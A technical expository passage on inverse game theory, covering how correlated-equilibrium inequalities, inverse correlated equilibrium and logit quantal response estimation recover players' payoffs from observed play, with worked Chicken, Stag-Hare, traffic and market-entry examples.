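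Friedman and colleagues tested whether this happens among people, using pairs who played many rounds without signals. In a game with three actions each, where the only Nash equilibrium is worth 100 to each player, average play came close to a correlated equilibrium worth 150. In Chicken, some treatments produced play close to a pure Nash equilibrium. In others, many pairs colluded by both yielding, which earned them 500 each although either could have earned 600 by daring. This is not a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, and an observer who assumed it was would wrongly infer that yielding to a yielder is worth at least as much as daring. Repeated play therefore supports assuming a correlated equilibrium only if the players are adapting to past payoffs. If they are holding each other to a bargain, the observer needs a repeated-game model.

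A third case comes from pooling data. Any average of equilibria of one game is a correlated equilibrium, so a record that mixes days on which drivers settled on different Nash equilibria still satisfies the inequalities, and the observer does not have to sort the days by equilibrium. The observer also loses nothing if the players acted independently, because the inequalities then reduce to the Nash equilibrium conditions.

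### Chicken from the observer's side

Suppose an observer of a Chicken game sees (yield, yield), (yield, dare) and (dare, yield) a third of the time each, and never sees both players dare. Write $u(Y,D)$ for player 1's payoff when it yields and the other dares, and likewise for the rest. When player 1 yields, the other player is equally likely to yield or dare. When player 1 dares, the other always yields. After cancelling the common factor of 1/3, player 1's payoffs must satisfy

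$$u(Y,Y) + u(Y,D) \ge u(D,Y) + u(D,D), \qquad u(D,Y) \ge u(Y,Y).$$

Payoffs of $u(Y,Y)=6$, $u(Y,D)=2$, $u(D,Y)=7$ and $u(D,D)=0$ pass both tests, since 8 is at least 7 and 7 is at least 6. The two inequalities combine into

$$u(Y,D) - u(D,D) \;\ge\; u(D,Y) - u(Y,Y) \;\ge\; 0.$$

So player 1 must gain at least as much by yielding to a darer as by daring against a yielder, and neither gain can be negative. With the payoffs above, the gains are 2 and 1. Any payoffs that meet these conditions have the incentives of Chicken, or of a borderline case in which the player is indifferent, but the conditions would also allow a first gain of 200.

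Each player yields two-thirds of the time. An observer who knew only that, and assumed a Nash equilibrium, would conclude that the first gain is exactly twice the second, a more precise answer than the joint record supports. This happens to be correct for these payoffs, but the reasoning is wrong because independent players would both dare in one meeting out of nine, and the joint record contains no such meeting.

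### A linear program for payoffs

Kuleshov and Schrijvers extend these inequalities to games with many players. A table of payoffs for every joint action would be far too large, so they assume that each player's payoff is a sum of values attached to a limited number of outcomes:

$$u_i(a) = \sum_{o \in O_i(a)} v_i(o),$$

where $O_i(a)$ is the set of outcomes that affect player $i$ when the players choose $a$. If drivers choose routes, an outcome is a particular road with a particular number of cars on it, and its value is the delay with the sign reversed. Ten drivers with three routes each have 59,049 joint actions. If the network has eight roads, each driver's payoffs depend on at most 80 values.

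For each player and each pair of actions $j$ and $k$, there is one constraint, that the player must not gain by playing $k$ whenever it would have played $j$:

$$\sum_{o} v_i(o)\,\big[\Pr(j \text{ and } o) - \Pr(j \text{ and } o \text{ after switching to } k)\big] \ge 0.$$

The bracket depends only on observed play. Ten drivers with three routes each give 60 such constraints. To calculate the probabilities for a road, the observer needs the chance that exactly $L$ other drivers use it. When drivers choose independently, the observer can compute this chance by adding one driver at a time, without listing every combination of routes. The method requires play to be written as a mixture of independent distributions. Any finite record can be written this way, because each observed joint action can serve as a trivial component of the mixture.

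The observer then solves

$$\min_v \sum_i f(v_i) \quad \text{subject to the constraints above and } \sum_o v_i(o) = 1 \text{ for each } i.$$

The function $f$ can express a prior preference among payoffs. If any solution will do, $f$ can be zero, and the problem is then a linear program. Observations from several days with different road closures add constraints. If no solution exists, no payoffs of the assumed form, on the chosen scale, make the record a correlated equilibrium.

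Requiring the values to sum to one rules out the solution in which every outcome is worth zero, but it still allows other uninformative solutions, such as four payoffs of 1/4 in Chicken. Kuleshov and Schrijvers propose avoiding constant payoffs by choosing the non-negative values with the highest entropy, a measure of how evenly a total is spread. This cannot work, because entropy is highest when all the values are equal, which is the solution they want to avoid.

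An analyst could instead keep the payoffs between 0 and 1 and maximise the smaller of the two margins by which the Chicken inequalities hold. This gives $u(Y,D)=1$, $u(D,D)=0$ and $u(D,Y)-u(Y,Y)=1/2$. The incentives are in the correct two-to-one ratio, but yielding to a player who dares now ranks at least as high as every other outcome, whereas it ranks third of four in the true game. This method still cannot recover the term that depends only on the other player's action.

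Real records also violate some constraints, if only because of sampling error, so the analyst has to look for payoffs that come close to satisfying them. *Suboptimality Loss for Inverse Learning from Imperfect Equilibria* (2026) adds up what each player could have gained by deviating from each observed joint action, and chooses the payoffs that minimize the total. This is a convex problem when payoffs are linear in the unknowns. But the method treats each joint action separately, as an approximate Nash equilibrium. In the Chicken record, each player could gain 1 by daring whenever both yield, so the true payoffs incur a loss even if both players were following a signal and neither made a mistake. The method therefore suits noisy players who have no signal to follow.

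### Why working backwards can be easier

Every equilibrium condition multiplies probabilities by payoffs. The forward problem is to find the probabilities given the payoffs. In a Nash equilibrium, the probability of a joint action is the product of the players' separate probabilities, so the conditions are nonlinear, and nobody knows a fast general method for solving them, even for two players. In the inverse problem only the payoffs are unknown, so the conditions are linear whether play is a Nash or a correlated equilibrium. Kuleshov and Schrijvers therefore conclude that a Nash equilibrium is hard to compute but easy to rationalise.

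Finding a correlated equilibrium from payoffs and recovering payoffs from an equilibrium are both tractable, but finding the equilibrium takes more work. The program for recovering payoffs is small, whereas the linear program for finding an equilibrium has a variable for every joint action. *Polynomial Expectation Property for Max-Polymatrix Games* (2025) explains that the standard algorithm avoids this by working on the dual program, which has few variables, and building the equilibrium from a manageable number of independent distributions.

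Recovering payoffs is no longer easy when the observer does not know which players affect which. Kuleshov and Schrijvers prove that finding the payoffs and the structure together is NP-hard, so a method that was fast in every case would also give fast solutions to a large class of problems that have no known fast method. Their proof encodes one of these problems, 3-SAT, which is to find true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true". Each clause becomes a game and each variable a player, who plays the value listed for that variable in the clause. In every game, exactly one of the three players named in the clause has a link to an extra player, and the observer does not know which of the three it is.

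The construction forces a linked player to strictly prefer one action, and the same one in every game. The observer therefore cannot link a player both in a game where it plays True and in one where it plays False. Any consistent choice of links identifies a part of each clause that is true, and so solves the puzzle. An observer could check each combination of links with an easy linear program, but 20 games with three candidate structures each have about 3.5 billion combinations.

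### Predicting play without settling on payoffs

*Efficient Inverse Multiagent Learning* (2025) classifies both Kuleshov and Schrijvers's method and that of Waugh and colleagues as ways of computing an inverse correlated equilibrium, but the first returns payoffs and the second returns a prediction of play.

Waugh and colleagues take each payoff to be a weighted sum of measurements, $w \cdot \phi_i(a)$, with the same weights $w$ for every player. For a deviation $f$ by player $i$, they calculate the average change in the measurements:

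$$\rho_f(\sigma) = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \sigma}\big[\phi_i(f(a_i), a_{-i}) - \phi_i(a)\big].$$

The regret features $\rho_f(\sigma)$ are the changes in outcome that a player would get by switching actions. For example, switching from the highway to a back road might change a driver's travel time by −2 minutes and fuel use by +0.1 litres. The regret itself is $w \cdot \rho_f(\sigma)$, where $w$ represents how drivers weigh time against fuel. The observer can calculate the features without knowing $w$.

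Let $\tilde\sigma$ be the observed frequencies of joint actions and $\hat\sigma$ the prediction. Since the weights are unknown, the method requires that under every possible weighting the predicted play has no more regret than the observed play:

$$\max_f\, w \cdot \rho_f(\hat\sigma) \;\le\; \max_f\, w \cdot \rho_f(\tilde\sigma) \quad \text{for every } w.$$

Waugh and colleagues call this strong rationality. If it failed for some $w$, players with those weights would have more reason to deviate from the predicted play than from their actual play.

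There are infinitely many weightings to check, but a finite set of linear equations does the same job. Each of the prediction's regret features must be a weighted average of the observed ones:

$$\rho_f(\hat\sigma) = \sum_g \eta_{fg}\, \rho_g(\tilde\sigma), \qquad \eta_{fg} \ge 0, \quad \sum_g \eta_{fg} = 1.$$

We can see why by treating the observed regret features as points in space. If a predicted point lies outside the smallest convex shape that contains them, it lies further out than all of them in some direction, and weights pointing in that direction give the prediction more regret than any observed point. The predictions that satisfy the equations form the inverse correlated equilibrium polytope.

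The features determine how much freedom this leaves. If each of a player's four outcomes in the Chicken record has its own feature, the polytope contains only the observed distribution. A prediction with any chance of both players daring fails, because some weights make that outcome arbitrarily bad. The other equations cap the remaining three outcomes at a third each, so each must have exactly that probability. Adding features can only shrink the polytope, so the method generalises beyond its data only to the extent that a few features describe many outcomes. A version with slack lets the prediction violate the equations a little but penalises the violations.

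When the polytope contains many distributions, the method picks the one with the highest entropy, here meaning the most evenly spread probabilities. This choice gives the best worst-case log-loss, which is the average of minus the logarithm of the probability that the prediction gave to what happened. The solution has the form

$$\hat\sigma(a) = \frac{1}{Z(\lambda)} \exp\Big(-\sum_f \lambda_f \cdot r_f(a)\Big),$$

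where $r_f(a)$ is the change in measurements that deviation $f$ would cause at the joint action $a$, $\lambda_f$ is a vector of multipliers for that deviation, and $Z(\lambda)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Joint actions with high regret are therefore unlikely. The multipliers minimise the dual objective

$$\sum_f \max_g\, \lambda_f \cdot \rho_g(\tilde\sigma) + \log Z(\lambda),$$

whose gradient with respect to $\lambda_f$ is $\rho_{g^*}(\tilde\sigma) - \rho_f(\hat\sigma)$, where $g^*$ is the deviation with the most regret in the data under $\lambda_f$. An algorithm starts with some multipliers, computes the predicted probabilities, finds $g^*$ for each deviation, adjusts the multipliers to reduce the objective, and repeats.

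Seven drivers with four routes each have 84 possible route switches in total. With four measurements, this gives 672 dual variables, compared with more than 30,000 in the original form. Each step still sums over all 16,384 joint actions, unless the game's structure allows a shortcut.

The number of observations required grows slowly because the method needs only the regret features, not the whole joint distribution. With $|\Phi|$ deviations and $K$ measurements,

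$$M \ge \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2} \log \frac{2|\Phi|K}{\delta}$$

observations are enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the regret in the sample exceeds the true regret by at most $\varepsilon\Delta\|w\|_1$ for every $w$. Here Δ is the largest change in any measurement and $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute weights. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 5%, the seven drivers need about 1,900 observations. An eighth driver would quadruple the number of joint actions but add fewer than 30 observations to the bound.

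### The experiments

Waugh and colleagues tested the method on this seven-driver game. They generated play from an approximate correlated equilibrium that maximised the total payoff of drivers who cared mostly about travel time and a little about fuel. The baselines were a smoothed table of joint-action frequencies, a logistic model based on the features of outcomes, and single-agent inverse reinforcement learning applied to each driver separately. With few observations, their method predicted play better than all three baselines, and its accuracy was close to its best after 16 observations. The frequency table predicted better only after about 10,000.

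They then changed the game and predicted play in the new version from observations of the old one. The table shows log-loss, where lower is better.

| Change to the game | Logistic model | Waugh and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|
| New highway | 4.177 | 3.093 |
| Extra driver | 4.060 | 3.477 |
| Fuel matters more | 3.498 | 3.137 |
| Roadworks on the main road | 3.345 | 2.965 |

A perfect prediction would score about 2.7, so in the new-highway game the method removed roughly three-quarters of the logistic model's avoidable error. The paper gives a score of about 6.8 for a uniform guess, which doesn't match 16,384 equally likely outcomes in either natural logarithms or bits, so it is safer to use the scores to compare methods than to read them as probabilities. The reduction in error is encouraging, but the test favoured the method because the simulated drivers played a correlated equilibrium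 and had payoffs linear in the measured features.

The later experiment on hotel chains entering markets in Texas had neither guarantee. Nobody knows the chains' true payoffs, so data of this kind can test predictions of entry but cannot show whether recovered payoffs are right. (Economists also use a relative of the concept, Bayes correlated equilibrium, for entry by firms with private information.)

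Simulations with known payoffs can test how well a method recovers them. *Inverse Learning in 2×2 Games* (Aguirre Salazar, Moatemri and Tatarenko, 2026) compared a different linear program for inverse correlated equilibrium, published in 2013, with a maximum-likelihood method that fits payoffs and a correlated equilibrium together. On simulated traffic at a junction, the linear program's average error per weight was 0.111 with either 500 or 2,000 observations. This is only slightly better than guessing zero for every weight, which would have given an error of 0.125 because each driver's eight true weights sum to one. The maximum-likelihood method's error was 0.017.

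Its advantage probably comes partly from variation in the drivers' speeds and distances. In a single fixed game, all payoffs that make the observed frequencies a correlated equilibrium fit those frequencies equally well, so likelihood cannot distinguish between payoffs that satisfy the inequalities. When the simulated drivers had no coordinating signal, neither correlated-equilibrium method matched their behaviour. A model of drivers who respond noisily to each other's last action predicted 72.6% of actions.

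### One set of weights for everyone

In Waugh and colleagues' model, every driver puts the same value on a minute. A driver late for work and one out for pleasure can differ only if some measured feature captures the difference. An analyst can relax this assumption by giving each driver separate copies of the features, so seven drivers with four measurements have 28 weights. The sample bound then rises only to about 2,300 observations, but the polytope can shrink, and the method can no longer pool data from different drivers to estimate one set of weights.

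The method also does not need to find the weights. Each deviation has its own vector of multipliers, and these vectors need not agree. In the 2011 version of the paper, Waugh and colleagues average them into one estimate of the payoffs and claim in the abstract to recover a reward function. They drop that claim from the 2013 abstract. They do guarantee that if the observed play was an ε-correlated equilibrium under the true weights, the prediction is one too, provided that the method considers every way a player could remap its own actions. Predicting play in a changed game also requires assuming that weights that gave low regret in the old game give low regret in the new one.

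This may be enough for a city planning a highway. The prediction shows how traffic would spread over the routes, how many minutes drivers would save and how much more fuel they would burn, but not whether drivers would consider the time saved worth the extra fuel, which depends on the weights. The method also cannot carry over a habit of choosing one equilibrium over another. Waugh and colleagues note that strong rationality treats players as indifferent among correlated equilibria, so if drivers had always settled on the equilibrium with the least total delay, the method would have no basis for predicting the same on the new roads.

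## Recovering payoffs from noisy choices

The inequalities of a correlated equilibrium can only rule out payoffs. If players make mistakes, and make a mistake less often the more it lowers their payoff, then how often a player chooses an action also shows how good it is. An observer can then estimate payoffs with the statistical methods economists use to study the choices of shoppers and commuters. McKelvey and Palfrey introduced these methods to game theory in 1995 with quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

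### From payoff shocks to choice probabilities

Suppose a player's action $j$ has expected payoff $\bar u_j$. The player adds a random shock $\varepsilon_j$ to each payoff and takes the action with the largest total. The shock may be a calculation error, or something the player cares about but the model omits, such as being late that morning.

The logit rule follows if the shocks are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution, in which a shock is below $x$ with probability $\exp(-e^{-\beta x})$. (Shifting all the shocks to give them a mean of zero changes nothing.) The player chooses $j$ if every other action has a lower total. For a given $\varepsilon_j = x$, action $k$ has a lower total with probability $\exp(-e^{-\beta(x + \bar u_j - \bar u_k)})$. Multiplying these probabilities together and averaging over $x$ gives

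$$\int \beta e^{-\beta x} \exp\Big(-e^{-\beta x}\sum_k e^{\beta(\bar u_k - \bar u_j)}\Big)\,dx = \frac{1}{\sum_k e^{\beta(\bar u_k - \bar u_j)}} = \frac{e^{\beta \bar u_j}}{\sum_k e^{\beta \bar u_k}}.$$

The standard deviation of each shock is about $1.28/\beta$, so high precision means small shocks.

In a game, each player's expected payoffs depend on the other players' choice probabilities, which depend in turn on that player's own. A quantal response equilibrium (QRE) is a fixed point where every player follows the logit rule given everyone else's probabilities, so it differs from a Nash equilibrium with noise added afterwards. In the traveler's dilemma, two players each name a sum, both receive the lower one, and the player who named it also gets a bonus from the other. The Nash equilibrium is at the lowest possible sum, but Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response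 Equilibrium*, note that for some bonuses the logit QRE puts almost all its probability near the highest. An observer who interpreted high sums as Nash play plus random error would get the payoffs badly wrong.

### Estimation from observed frequencies

The observer does not have to solve for the fixed point. In equilibrium each player's beliefs about the others are correct, so the observed frequencies can serve as the beliefs. If payoffs are weighted sums of measurements, $w \cdot \phi_i(a)$, the observer uses the other players' frequencies to calculate the average measurements $\bar\phi_i(a_i)$ that each action would bring. The log odds of any two actions are then linear in the unknown weights:

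$$\log\frac{\sigma_i(a_i)}{\sigma_i(a_i')} = \beta\, w \cdot \big[\bar\phi_i(a_i) - \bar\phi_i(a_i')\big].$$

With more equations than unknowns they will not all hold exactly, so the observer chooses the weights that make the record most likely. If player $i$ chose $a_i$ on $N_i(a_i)$ occasions, this means maximising

$$\sum_i \sum_{a_i} N_i(a_i)\,\log \frac{\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\bar\phi_i(a_i)\big)}{\sum_{a_i'}\exp\big(\beta\, w\cdot\bar\phi_i(a_i')\big)}.$$

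This is an ordinary logit regression. The function is concave in $\beta w$, so a search cannot get stuck on a false peak.

Take a driver who reaches two junctions every day. At the first, going instead of waiting saves 4 seconds on average and raises the chance of hard braking by 10 percentage points, and the driver goes 60% of the time. At the second, it saves 4 seconds and raises the chance by 3 points, and the driver goes 80% of the time. With weights $w_t$ on a second saved and $-w_b$ on a hard stop, the two log odds are

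$$0.41 = \beta(4w_t - 0.10\,w_b), \qquad 1.39 = \beta(4w_t - 0.03\,w_b),$$

which give $\beta w_b \approx 14$ and $\beta w_t \approx 0.45$. The driver would therefore lose about 31 seconds to avoid one hard stop.

The older method calculates the equilibrium for each trial set of parameters and compares its probabilities with the data. It is slower, but it uses more of the theory because it also requires the predicted frequencies to be consistent with one another. Turocy's *Doing statistical game theory* (2016) puts the older method's practical limit at games with about 100 strategies in total, and credits the faster method to a 2005 paper by Patrick Bajari and Ali Hortaçsu.

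### Precision and the scale of payoffs

Choices reveal only the product of precision and payoffs, so the driver's two equations determine $\beta w_t$ and $\beta w_b$ but not β. The observer therefore needs a normalisation. Setting β = 1 measures payoffs in units of the player's noise. Setting $w_t = 1$ measures them in seconds and makes the precision 0.45 per second. The trade-off is 31 seconds either way.

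Comparisons between players depend on the normalisation. If a second driver has $\beta w_t = 0.9$, that driver may value time twice as much as the first or may choose more carefully. Analysts often assume that all players have the same precision, but whether this holds depends on the units used to measure payoffs. In an experiment Jack Ochs published in 1995, a point was worth four times as much money to one player as to the other. If the two players were equally precise with payoffs measured in money, their precisions would differ by a factor of four with payoffs measured in points.

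Changes in the stakes cause a similar problem. Suppose a player chooses an action worth 2 over one worth 1 73% of the time, which fits β = 1. If the payoffs rise to 20 and 10 and β stays the same, the logit rule predicts the better action 99.995% of the time. A rule that makes the probabilities proportional to a power of the payoffs would still predict 73%. Goeree and colleagues cite an experiment in which stakes rose from a few dollars to several hundred without the choices becoming less noisy. An observer who recovers payoffs from small decisions should therefore be wary of using the same β to predict large ones.

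### An experiment with known payoffs

Ochs's subjects played a version of matching pennies in which each player chooses A or B. Player 1 gets 4 points if both choose A and 1 point if both choose B. Player 2 gets 1 point if the choices differ. All other payoffs are zero. In the Nash equilibrium, player 1 chooses A half the time and player 2 chooses A a fifth of the time. The prize of 4 does not affect how often player 1 chooses A, because that frequency only has to make player 2 indifferent between A and B.

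McKelvey and Palfrey fitted QRE to these data after converting the points to cents, and Turocy reproduced their estimates of β. The table gives his estimates by both methods. Because the payoffs are known, the data can also test inversion. An observer who knew every payoff except player 1's prize of 4 could infer that prize from the frequencies. The last two columns show the inferred prize under Nash equilibrium and under logit QRE with a common precision per cent.

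| Rounds | Player 1 chose A | Player 2 chose A | β, solving for equilibrium | β, from frequencies | Prize if Nash | Prize if QRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–16 | 52.7% | 36.6% | 1.85 | 1.01 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
| 17–32 | 57.3% | 39.3% | 1.57 | 1.52 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 33–48 | 61.0% | 30.2% | 3.31 | 3.34 | 2.3 | 3.9 |
| 49–52 | 45.5% | 28.5% | effectively infinite | 0 | 2.5 | none fits |

In rounds 33–48, the QRE observer's estimate is close to the true prize. Player 2's payoffs are known, so the observer first estimates a precision of 3.4 from player 2's log odds, then uses it with player 1's log odds to estimate a prize of 3.9. The Nash observer assumes player 1 is indifferent and estimates a prize of only 2.3.

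In the first 16 rounds, QRE does hardly better than Nash because it assumes that both players have the same precision, and they don't. Given the true payoffs, player 1's choices imply a precision of 0.47 and player 2's imply 9.1. By rounds 33–48, the implied precisions are 3.1 and 3.4. This check requires the true payoffs, so an observer without them would have no warning that the early estimate was less than half the true value.

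In the last four rounds, each player more often chose the action with the lower expected payoff, given how the other was playing. No positive precision fits this. The frequency method therefore settles on coin-tossing and the equilibrium method on perfect play, which happens to be the nearest point on its curve. When the two methods disagree this much, the observer should doubt the model. These rounds are also a small part of the data, and player 1's frequency is not far from a half. (Turocy could not reproduce McKelvey and Palfrey's log-likelihood for the first block, −1,747 against his −2,796. The ratio is almost exactly 5/8, which would fit 1,280 choices per player instead of the 2,048 he assumed. The estimates of β depend only on the frequencies.)

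Short records give poor estimates even when the model is true. Turocy simulated 100 records of 50 plays each with β = 1.5. The estimates averaged 1.50 when he solved for equilibrium and 1.35 with the frequency method, but individual estimates ranged from 0 to more than 5 with both methods. He reports a similar downward bias for two other games, but his code passes the first game to the simulator each time, so it is unclear whether the bias extends to them.

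### When the equilibrium is not unique

The logit rule can also be derived as the strategy that maximises expected payoff plus $1/\beta$ times the strategy's entropy, a bonus for spreading choices evenly. This entropy regularisation gives each player exactly one best strategy against any given play by the others, but the game can still have more than one equilibrium, because these responses can have several fixed points. Freihaut and Ramponi incorrectly inferred a unique equilibrium from the unique responses when explaining their results with noisy players.

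In the Stag-Hare game, an equilibrium probability $p$ of choosing Stag solves

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(4p-1)}}.$$

Both players must have the same $p$, because each becomes more likely to choose Stag as the other does. At β = 5 this gives the three equilibria already mentioned, with $p$ at about 0.008, 0.17 and almost 1. The right side is an S-shaped curve in $p$ whose slope never exceeds β, so for β up to 1 it can equal $p$ at only one point. In fact the solution stays unique until β reaches about 3.6, when two more appear.

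The QRE is therefore guaranteed to be unique when precision is low enough, and how low depends on how strongly the players affect each other. Zero-sum games have a unique QRE at every precision. In matching pennies, player 1 plays A more often when player 2 does, while player 2 plays A less often when player 1 does, so one response curve rises, the other falls, and they cross once. The risk of multiple equilibria is greatest in coordination games with high-precision players.

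When a game has several equilibria, the payoffs and β no longer determine the probability of the data, so a likelihood method needs a rule for choosing an equilibrium. A common choice is to follow the branch that starts from uniformly random play at β = 0, as Turocy's software does. Suppose two players with β = 5 have settled near Hare and choose Stag 0.8% of the time. Under the true Stag-Hare payoffs, the probability of Stag on this branch is always at least one half, so the best fit is β = 0, which wrongly implies that the players choose at random. If the observer also lets the payoffs vary, this branch can fit the data only if meeting at Hare is worth more than meeting at Stag, which reverses the players' true preference.

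The frequency method avoids this error. When the partner chooses Stag 0.8% of the time, Stag is worth 0.97 less than Hare, and the log odds of Stag are −4.84. Dividing the log odds by the difference in value, −0.97, gives β = 5. But the method requires all the data to come from one equilibrium. If half of the pairs have settled near Hare and half near Stag, the pooled frequency of Stag is about 50%, and the estimate of β falls to 0.015.

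Searching over parameters is also harder because equilibria appear and vanish as β changes. If the likelihood is computed from the best-fitting equilibrium at each β, it can jump at β = 3.6, and a search that starts below that value has no gradient to follow across the jump.

### Can the model fit anything?

The results so far depend on the distribution of the shocks. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the analyst can choose that distribution freely, QRE can fit any behaviour that gives every action a positive probability, in any one-shot game. The result holds if the analyst drops either the assumption that the shocks to different actions are independent or the assumption that they have the same distribution.

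For example, a player might choose between two actions worth 1 and 2. The action worth 2 has no shock. The action worth 1 has a shock of +2 with probability 0.9 and −18 with probability 0.1, which averages to zero. The player then takes the worse action 90% of the time, because the +2 shock raises its payoff to 3. Other numbers would produce any other frequency.

Haile and colleagues point out that the frequencies from a single game would then contain no information about unknown payoffs, which is worse than partial identification. They think this matters little in experiments, where the payoffs are known. It matters much more in inverse game theory, where the observer is trying to recover the payoffs.

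In their 2018 primer, Goeree and colleagues reply that nearly all applied work assumes independent and identically distributed shocks, and that this assumption is enough to give strong predictions. They had answered an earlier draft of the objection in 2005 by defining regular QRE, which drops the shocks and restricts the choice probabilities directly. Every action must have a positive probability, and the probabilities must change smoothly with expected payoffs. Raising an action's expected payoff, with the others fixed, must make it more likely (responsiveness). An action with a higher expected payoff must be more likely than one with a lower payoff (monotonicity).

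These conditions rule out some behaviour. In ordinary matching pennies, each player wins or loses 1. If one of player 1's winning payoffs rises to 9, only a sixth of all possible pairs of choice frequencies are consistent with any regular QRE.

A payoff estimate depends partly on the logit formula. In rounds 33–48 of Ochs's experiment, player 1 chose A more than half the time, so by monotonicity A had the higher expected payoff. Since player 2 chose A 30.2% of the time, the prize must exceed 0.698/0.302, or 2.3 points. Getting from this lower bound to the estimate of 3.9 requires the logit formula and the common precision.

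Monotonicity, the assumption that players choose options with higher average payoffs more often, can fail for ordinary reasons. Goeree and colleagues give an example with three options worth 1, 2 and 3 on average. The payoff shocks are normally distributed, with a variance of 10 for the first option and 0.01 for the other two. The player takes the worst option about 26% of the time (the paper says about half) and the middle one almost never. A driver might choose routes this way if one road is usually slow but sometimes empty, and the driver can check traffic before leaving. An observer who assumed that all the options had the same shock distribution would rank the worst option above the middle one.

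Watching several games allows tests that do not need the logit formula or monotonicity. They assume instead that the distribution of the shocks stays the same when the payoffs change. If a player's expected payoffs move from $\bar u$ to $\bar u'$ between two games and its choice probabilities from $\sigma$ to $\sigma'$, then QRE requires

$$\sum_j (\bar u_j' - \bar u_j)(\sigma_j' - \sigma_j) \ge 0.$$

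With two actions, this means that a player cannot choose an action less often when its advantage grows. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, use this condition and its extension to longer cycles of games. They had subjects play a series of matching-pennies games with different payoffs, and rejected QRE when they pooled everyone's choices. When they tested subjects individually, they failed to reject it for more than half. People who differ in precision could produce this pattern, since each may follow QRE while their average does not. But a test of one person uses fewer choices, so it is less likely to detect a violation.

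Ochs's data fail the two-game condition if each block of rounds counts as a separate game. Between the first block and the third, player 1's expected gain from choosing A fell from 0.23 to 0.14 cents, yet player 1 chose A more often. The subjects probably became more precise with practice, which would violate the assumption that the shocks stay the same.

An observer who does not know the payoffs can still use these inequalities. Given the observed frequencies, they are linear in the payoffs, so a linear program can find payoffs that satisfy them. Haile and colleagues also suggest a weaker assumption, that a player's shocks do not change when only the opponent's payoffs do. An experimenter could change player 2's payoffs and see how player 1 responds to the shift in player 2's behaviour, while keeping player 1's own payoffs fixed.

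### Differentiating through the equilibrium

If payoffs depend on many parameters, such as the weights of a neural network that takes road conditions as input, trying values one at a time is impractical. The observer needs to know how a small change in each parameter would change the equilibrium. Chun Kai Ling, Fei Fang and Zico Kolter showed in 2018 how to calculate these effects for two-player zero-sum games and use them to learn payoffs from observed play.

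Write the equilibrium condition as $\sigma = f(\sigma, \theta)$, where θ contains the payoff parameters. Differentiating both sides and rearranging gives

$$\frac{d\sigma}{d\theta} = \left(I - \frac{\partial f}{\partial \sigma}\right)^{-1} \frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The last factor is the direct effect of the parameter, and the inverse matrix accounts for the players' responses to one another. In the Stag-Hare game, let $x$ be the payoff from meeting at Stag, which is 3 in the true game. The formula becomes

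$$\frac{dp}{dx} = \frac{\beta\, p^2(1-p)}{1 - \beta(x+1)\,p(1-p)}.$$

At β = 1, where $p$ is 0.94, the derivative is 0.068. Raising $x$ by 0.1 raises the probability of Stag by about 0.7 percentage points, of which 0.5 is the direct effect. A learning algorithm computes the equilibrium, multiplies this derivative by the derivative of the likelihood with respect to $p$, adjusts $x$, and repeats.

The formula also shows where the method fails. When β is near 3.6 and the two new equilibria have just appeared, the denominator at those equilibria is close to zero, so the derivative is very large. At β = 5, the derivative depends on which equilibrium the solver found. It is negative at the middle equilibrium, so raising the payoff for Stag makes Stag less likely. It is about 0.0004 at the equilibrium near Hare, because players who almost never both choose Stag reveal almost nothing about the payoff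 for doing so.

*Inverse Matrix Games with Unique Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Yu, Salfity and colleagues, 2022) avoids these problems by restricting the payoffs. Player $i$'s actions have costs $b_i + \sum_j C_{ij}x_j$, where $x_j$ is player $j$'s mixed strategy, and the blocks $C_{ij}$ form one matrix $C$. The equilibrium is unique at every precision if the blocks $C_{ii}$ are symmetric and $C + C^\top$ is positive semidefinite, meaning that $z^\top(C + C^\top)z \geq 0$ for every vector $z$. After each gradient step, the algorithm moves $C$ to the nearest matrix that meets these conditions. *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) extends the approach to a class of Markov games.

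The condition is strict. Ordinary matrix games lack the blocks $C_{ii}$, which let a player's cost for an action depend on how often that player uses it. For two players, the condition then requires $C_{12} = -C_{21}^\top$, so one player gains whatever the other loses through their interaction. The Stag-Hare game fails this condition at every precision, even where its equilibrium is unique.

Yu and colleagues mainly use the method to design tolls and subsidies, where a planner may choose any costs that lead to the desired behaviour and has good reason to prefer a unique outcome. An observer, however, cannot choose the players' payoffs. If two hunters always choose Stag together, a model of this kind without self-terms cannot represent their shared interest in coordinating. It would have to account for their choices another way, for example by assuming that each hunter prefers Stag whatever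 the other does.

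## Estimating payoffs when a game has several equilibria

Economists who study why firms enter markets can rarely avoid multiple equilibria by restricting the payoffs. They want to measure how much a firm loses when a rival enters, and that loss creates the extra equilibria. They also tend to see each market only once, with no record of how its firms arrived at the outcome.

### Two firms, either of which could be alone

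Two firms decide whether to enter a market. A firm that stays out earns zero, and firm $i$'s profit from entering is

$$\pi_i = b_i + \varepsilon_i - \delta\, y_{-i}.$$

Here $b_i$ is the firm's base profit, $\varepsilon_i$ is a shock that varies from market to market, and $y_{-i}$ is 1 if the rival enters and 0 if not. Both firms know both shocks, but the observer knows neither. The observer wants to recover the base profits and $\delta$, the loss from facing a rival, using a record of which firms entered in many markets.

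Let both base profits be 0, let δ be 1, and let the shocks be independent draws from a standard normal distribution. A firm stays out if its shock is below 0 and enters if its shock is above 1, whatever its rival does. If its shock is between 0 and 1, it enters only if the rival stays out. This gives the following pure-strategy equilibria.

| Shocks | Who enters | Share of markets |
|---|---|---|
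| Both below 0 | Neither | 0.250 |
| Both above 1 | Both | 0.025 |
| Firm 1's above 0 and firm 2's below 0, or firm 1's above 1 and firm 2's between 0 and 1 | Only firm 1 | 0.304 |
| The same with the firms swapped | Only firm 2 | 0.304 |
| Both between 0 and 1 | Only firm 1, or only firm 2 | 0.117 |

The last row is difficult because either firm could be the sole entrant when both shocks fall between 0 and 1. Each shock does so with probability 0.341, so both do with probability 0.117. Firm 1 is therefore the sole entrant in at least 30.4% of markets, and in 42.1% if it is the one that enters in every ambiguous market.

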